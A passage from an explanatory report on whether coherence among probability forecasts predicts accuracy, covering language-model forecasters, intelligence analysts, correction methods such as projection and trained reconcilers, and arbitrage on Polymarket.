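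### Evidence from language models

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 from news articles, all resolved by late August 2024. The table shows how their market-based measure of conflict correlates with the Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with more conflicts tended to be less accurate. The last row shows how the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, correlate with the Brier score.

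| Measure | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-step conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| General knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

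The complement check is the easiest to build, but on the news questions, forecasters who did better on it tended to be less accurate. All ten checks together were only slightly better guides to accuracy than the general knowledge test, which has nothing to do with forecasting. With so few forecasters, the differences of 0.07 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance. The advantage was larger for Paleka and colleagues' other measure, which compares conflicts with sampling error and gave 0.85 and 0.66.

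The conditional check looks much more promising as a guide to accuracy. Choosing the best of ten checks after seeing the results makes it look better than it is, but the three-step version also did well on both sets of questions. A plausible reason is that a forecaster can't pass by answering 50% to every question and has to work out how one event affects the probability of another. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than constant 50% answers, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the case for a correlation.

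Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match between coherence and accuracy in their stock-return forecasts. Across fifteen models, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91. Guaranteed profit differed about a hundredfold between the most and least coherent models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy.

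Part of that correlation is automatic, because Andrews and Sarkar measured both quantities on the same 14 events and, by the dominance theorem, incoherence itself worsens the Brier score. Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean profit of 0.1994, so incoherence must account for at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003, of its Brier score. Brier scores across all the models span a range of 0.019. Memorization may also have contributed. The training data of several models run past the dates of the returns, and a model that had memorized those returns would be both accurate and coherent. Andrews and Sarkar note that memorization could affect the accuracy scores of every model except GPT-OSS-120B, which was released before the period they studied.

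*Latent Coherence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on single answers from language models. It tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability and separates conflicts that persist when the wording changes from those that come and go. Within every model, large conflicts were a sign of inaccurate answers. But three of the four families of questions were synthetic problems with exact solutions, so they are closer to the turtle task than to an election forecast.

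### A model that reviews the forecasts

FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made by AI agents, used a broader idea of consistency in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. Nine agents answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions, which had already resolved, by researching them on a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes. A reviewing model then went through each agent's forecasts in date order, looked for related questions whose answers did not fit together, and revised those answers. Each agent's score is the average size of the revisions, in percentage points per question.

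FutureSearch gives the example of an agent that puts the chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance that it invades Austria at 7%. These numbers break no rule of probability, but they imply that if Russia invades such a country, Austria has an 88% chance of being among its targets, which is absurd. The reviewer would raise the 8% a little and cut the 7% a lot.

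The agent built on Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate and needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate and needed the most, 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency score, which doesn't use outcomes, separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while the Brier score separated 22. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch found no signs that the agent had seen outcomes, but it treats that agent's ranking as provisional.

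This score depends on much more than the probability axioms. Recognizing that Austria is an unlikely target requires some knowledge of Europe, so the reviewer's own knowledge may affect the score. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents whose answers it leaves unchanged will tend to be accurate, whether or not consistency is related to accuracy.

The revised forecasts had better Brier scores than the originals for all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Less consistent agents tended to gain more. FutureSearch concludes that removing the inconsistencies recovered lost accuracy, but the same pattern would appear if the reviewer knew more than the weaker agents. Having the same model revise each forecast without seeing the related ones would test this. If those revisions predicted accuracy equally well, consistency would not be the explanation.

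FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its product includes the reviewing step, as it explains to customers in *World Modeling*. However, it has published every revision for five of the nine agents, so outsiders can judge how many of those revisions depend on logic and how many on knowledge of the world.

### How much to infer

The samples of models are small, and the models in them are related. Several of FutureSearch's nine agents use the same model with different settings or software. Even if the agents were independent, a rough 95% interval around a correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.4 to 0.97. For Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models, the equivalent interval is about 0.76 to 0.97, but it applies only to next-day stock returns.

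General ability could produce the correlation without any direct link between coherence and accuracy, because better models may do better at both. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. In people, measured intelligence seems too weakly related to either to be the whole explanation. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of students in which intelligence correlated 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only link between accuracy and coherence, they would correlate at only about 0.17 × 0.28, or 0.05, though imperfect tests would make this an underestimate. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that skill in Bayesian reasoning and attention to base rates predict accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

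Random variation also worsens both accuracy and coherence. If every forecast contains independent random error with variance σ², the expected Brier score rises by σ², and the expected squared gap in a complement pair rises by 2σ². Error with a standard deviation of five percentage points therefore adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, nearly as much as FutureSearch's largest gain. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, its Brier score fell by 6.6%. Conflicts in complements and partitions fell by 42%, and conflicts in nested events fell by 53%. This suggests that noise matters a good deal for that forecaster, though it hardly mattered for GPT-OSS-120B.

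Whether a common cause is a problem depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar forecasters can use the correlation whatever its cause. A developer who adjusts a forecaster until it passes the checks can't rely on the correlation, because the adjustment may improve coherence without improving ability. Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable gain in accuracy when they made a forecaster more consistent on particular checks.

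A good coherence score is also weaker evidence of accuracy than a bad score is of inaccuracy. FutureSearch acknowledges that constant answers of 50% would pass, so its measure depends on the individual forecasts being reasonable. The company argues that reasonable forecasts are unlikely to be consistent and wrong, since they would all have to be wrong in a coordinated way. But a single false assumption can cause such errors. For example, a forecaster who wrongly believes that both governments want the treaty will give high, coherent probabilities to signing, ratification and every later step.

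That risk probably grows with the horizon, since forecasts about the 2050s rest on assumptions that nothing will correct for decades. Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence on returns two, five and ten years ahead and found mean guaranteed profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, so the check works at long range. Nobody yet knows how accurate those forecasts are. FutureSearch recommends consistency as the best signal available for long horizons, arguing that nothing in the measure favours 30-day questions over 30-year ones. Its evidence comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months, and even over that range forecasters' accuracy rankings can change. In FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tied on questions 30 days ahead, but one was clearly worse at 60 days. Once the questions that Paleka and colleagues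 wrote about events up to 2028 resolve, they will allow a test over several years.

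## Correcting incoherent forecasts, by calculation and by trading

The treaty forecaster gave signing by June a probability of 0.40 and signing by December only 0.35. Projection replaces these with the nearest coherent pair, 0.375 for both. The table shows the squared errors before and after projection.

| What happens | Both forecasts, before | Both forecasts, after | June alone, before | June alone, after |
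|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by June | 0.7825 | 0.78125 | 0.360 | 0.391 |
| Signed between June and December | 0.5825 | 0.53125 | 0.160 | 0.141 |
| Not signed by December | 0.2825 | 0.28125 | 0.160 | 0.141 |

The total for the pair falls in every row, as the dominance theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not guarantee that each forecast improves. If the governments sign by June, the June forecast was already too low and projection has made it lower, so someone who cares only about the June deadline would have done better to leave it alone.

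Projection splits the change evenly because it uses only the two numbers. Yuan and colleagues point out that this can make a good forecast worse. Suppose the evidence supported 0.40 for June and 0.50 for December. Projection would pull the June forecast away from 0.40 and leave December at 0.375, still much too low. A person who read the forecaster's reasons might notice that the December forecast had ignored a round of talks in the autumn, and correct only the December forecast.

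Conditional forecasts cause a further difficulty. The rules for complements, partitions and nested events are linear, so the average of two coherent sets is also coherent, and the proof that projection helps depends on this. The conditional rule multiplies two forecasts, so averaging can break coherence. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.2 for signing, 0.8 for ratification given signing and 0.16 for both, and another gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16. Each set is coherent, but their average of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16 is incoherent, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

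As a result, moving to the nearest coherent set can increase the penalty. The treaty forecaster gave 0.40 for the governments signing by June, 0.50 for ratification if they do, and 0.30 for both. The nearest coherent set is about 0.44, 0.53 and 0.23, which raises the penalty from 1.10 to about 1.13 if the governments sign and ratify. Another coherent set, about 0.43, 0.56 and 0.24, has a lower penalty than the original in every outcome (counting the conditional forecast only if the governments sign by June), but ordinary projection doesn't produce it.

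### Correcting analysts' judgments

Projection makes the largest corrections when people's probabilities sum to far more than 1. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts which of four tribes a detainee in an invented region belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it, so the researchers could calculate the right probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent.

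Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach for judging rival explanations against the evidence. Their probabilities for the four tribes summed to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the other half. When the analysts judged only whether the detainee was friendly or hostile, the sums averaged 0.95 and 0.98. Support theory predicts this pattern, in which probabilities sum to more than 1 for four options and about 1 for two.

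Projecting a set like 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sums to 1.2, means subtracting 0.05 from each number. Correcting every analyst's answers this way cut the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then cut it to 0.09, for a total reduction of 61%.

The 35% reduction in error is also less impressive than it looks, because projection cut the error of Mandel and colleagues' randomly generated answers by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Giving every tribe 25%, which ignores the evidence, would have produced an error of about 0.135, slightly lower than the analysts' average after correction. Projection removed the excess from the analysts' totals but added no information about which tribe was more likely. Averaging did add some, since the analysts' averaged answers came closer to ranking the tribes correctly as the groups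 grew, while averages of random answers did not.

The nearest coherent set isn't always the most accurate one either. Dividing each probability by the total, a cruder method, gave an error of 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the nearest coherent set. This example has only one detainee and one set of right answers, so it doesn't show which method is better in general.

### Correcting language models

Paleka and colleagues automated the correction in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the system writes a related one, such as its complement, and asks a language model for a probability on each. It then treats the two probabilities as market prices, calculates the coherent values to which a trader seeking a guaranteed profit would move them, and returns the new probability for the original question. For the treaty forecaster's complement pair, it would return about 0.375 instead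 of 0.40.

This doesn't guarantee that the system's answers are coherent, because the system pairs each new question with another related question. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the first question, the system pairs it with the second and returns about 0.55. When asked the second, it pairs it with the third and returns about 0.65. Repeating the procedure on its own output shrinks the gap between the answers, but each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, to as many as 16 per question after four rounds. Complements improved the most, probably because the complement of a complement is the original question, so the system corrects the same pair whichever question it is asked.

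In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the corrected forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction. Correcting for complements and paraphrases together improved consistency on both. But the corrections didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks, or accuracy. These were small experiments with one cheap model and three kinds of check, so a broader correction might do better. Paleka and colleagues worry that a model trained to pass a fixed list of checks would learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to fail.

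Training for accuracy seems to carry over to coherence more readily. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended only on the outcomes and the model's stated probabilities. As Andrews notes, the training did not target consistency, yet conflicts on the questions that resolve by 2028 became smaller overall, though results on complements got worse. The size of the overall improvement is unclear, because the reported gain in the market-based score is 44% in the main text and 15% in the appendix.

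Part of this improvement may reflect lower confidence. Because the market-based score penalizes gaps more heavily near 0 and 1, a model can improve its score by learning to avoid extreme probabilities, without closing the gaps. In one published example, the model's confidence in a wrong answer about US tariffs fell from 0.85 to 0.6 during training.

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve coherence and accuracy together. They started with questions from ForecastBench, a public test for forecasting systems, and added related questions to each. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster answered every question separately and gave reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read each group of about seven questions, with the forecasts and reasons, and produced a new probability for every question.

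The smaller model's training used three roughly equal penalties: the Brier score on the original questions, the size of the conflicts, and the distance from the first forecasts. On 1,587 test questions released between May and July 2026, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of conflict fell by 82% to 90%. The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions that lack one ingredient. Negative numbers are improvements.

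| Method | Brier score | Conflicts in complements and partitions | Conflicts in nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent, without the reasons | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Full method without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without the penalty for conflicts | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
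| Full method with ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Most of the gain in accuracy depended on the reasons. Without them, the trained model did about as well as projection. Removing the penalty for conflicts, or replacing the related questions with repeated answers to the same question, made the forecasts less coherent but did not significantly change the Brier score in this experiment. The full method removed far more of the conflicts than averaging ten runs did, but its advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant.

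GPT-5.1's reconciled forecasts satisfied every rule but were worse than the original forecasts. Projection improved the forecasts slightly, even though the Brier score counted only the original questions, and the dominance theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement on those alone. Splitting the correction evenly between each question and its complement was probably not the best choice. The forecaster had done worse on the complements, with a Brier score of 0.176, than on the original questions, so moving the complements further would have made sense.

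Projection takes little computation and is sufficient for someone who only needs coherent probabilities. The trained model is worth considering when accuracy matters and the forecaster's reasons are available, but it has to run once for every question in a group. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time kept them from trying large groups.

### Removing incoherence by trading

On a prediction market, traders can make a real Dutch book against incoherent prices. Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, sells Yes and No shares in each possible outcome, and each share pays $1 if it proves right. Suppose three candidates are running for one seat and their Yes shares cost $0.30, $0.30 and $0.35. A trader who buys one of each spends $0.95 and is certain to receive $1. If the Yes prices sum to more than $1, the trader can buy the No shares instead. Either way, this trading, known as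 *arbitrage*, pushes the prices back towards coherence.

The prices can still fail to sum to 1, because traders have no reason to correct them unless the profit exceeds the cost of collecting it. If fees on a full set come to $0.02, nobody gains by correcting a sum of 0.99. The trader must also buy the shares one after another, and a price may move before the last purchase. And the money is tied up until the market settles, so a set that costs $0.98 and pays $1 a year later earns about 2%, less than many savings accounts pay.

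Thin order books, with few shares on offer at the quoted price, limit the profit further. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) studied nested events in 173 basketball games. A team that wins by at least two points has also won, so a bet on the larger margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. They found 290 episodes in which traders could have profited from prices in the wrong order, nearly all during play. The median episode during play lasted 16 seconds, and the median return was about 1%. In 77% of the cases, thin order books limited a trader to about 15 shares on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents.

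*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) shows the effect of locked-up money more clearly by examining a tool that Polymarket provides for questions with several outcomes. With candidates A, B and C, a No share on A plus a No share on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes share on C. The tool lets traders swap the two No shares for the cash and the Yes share immediately. A trader who finds underpriced No shares can therefore buy them, convert them, sell the Yes share and reuse the money. Polymarket offers no reverse swap, so a trader who finds underpriced Yes shares usually has to buy one for every outcome and wait for the result.

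In sampled hours between mid-April and mid-May 2026, Gebele and colleagues recorded 2,098 episodes in which the Yes side was too cheap after fees, and only 36 in which the No side was. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no conversion tool, the numbers for the two sides were similar. This suggests that the tool makes a large difference, but the trading system and trading volume also changed, which may explain some of it. Of 624 episodes whose length they examined, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes.

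From a separate record of trades on events listed up to the end of 2025, they estimate that arbitrage earned about $1.12 million, 97% of it through the conversion tool. Much of this total depends on estimated prices for shares that traders had not yet sold. It excludes $382,000 that three accounts made within seven minutes, which looked more like a coordinated transfer than ordinary trading. The median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, probably because more traders were competing for the same opportunities.

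*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that arbitrage profits on Polymarket totaled about $40 million from April 2024 to April 2025. About $29 million came from questions with several outcomes and $10.6 million from buying or selling both Yes and No on the same outcome. Gebele and colleagues' estimate for the same year is much smaller, at $291,424.

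The results differ mainly because the two groups count different trades as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues combined all of a trader's purchases within about an hour. Suppose someone buys candidate A at $0.50 and, after bad news for B, buys B at $0.40 half an hour later. The pair cost $0.90, but the two prices may have summed to $1 at every moment. The trader took a risk by holding only A in between, and was lucky. Saguillo and colleagues also counted trades that left out unlikely outcomes, filling in an estimated price, although a trader who leaves one out can lose everything if it happens. Gebele and colleagues required either a conversion within about ten seconds of the purchases or a complete set bought within ten minutes.

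They also excluded Yes and No pairs on a single outcome, because Polymarket builds both sides from the same orders. In a week of data from May 2026, the two sides matched exactly apart from 20 isolated glitches. Cheng and colleagues found only seven usable opportunities of this kind in the basketball games they studied. Conditions may have differed in 2024, but the narrower estimate seems the better guide to how much traders earned from prices that were incoherent at one moment. The $40 million is closer to what traders gained by assembling cheap combinations over time, and they took real risk for some of it.

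Platforms can remove some incoherence by design. Gebele and colleagues built a prototype of the missing conversion and found that it would need little more processing than the existing one. Kalshi, a rival market, releases money that traders' combined positions can no longer lose, so less of their money is tied up while they wait. A site that collects forecasts instead of trades can do this more easily, by refusing any answer whose probabilities don't sum to 100% or by rescaling them itself, which would have removed the analysts' excess in the tribe experiment.

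Such rules work only within a single question. If a site asks about June and December separately, someone still has to notice that the questions are related. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets that were due to settle on the day of the 2024 US election. It classified 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers narrowed them to 13 by reading them. Traders had made about $95,000 from inconsistencies between those pairs, a tiny part of the $40 million.
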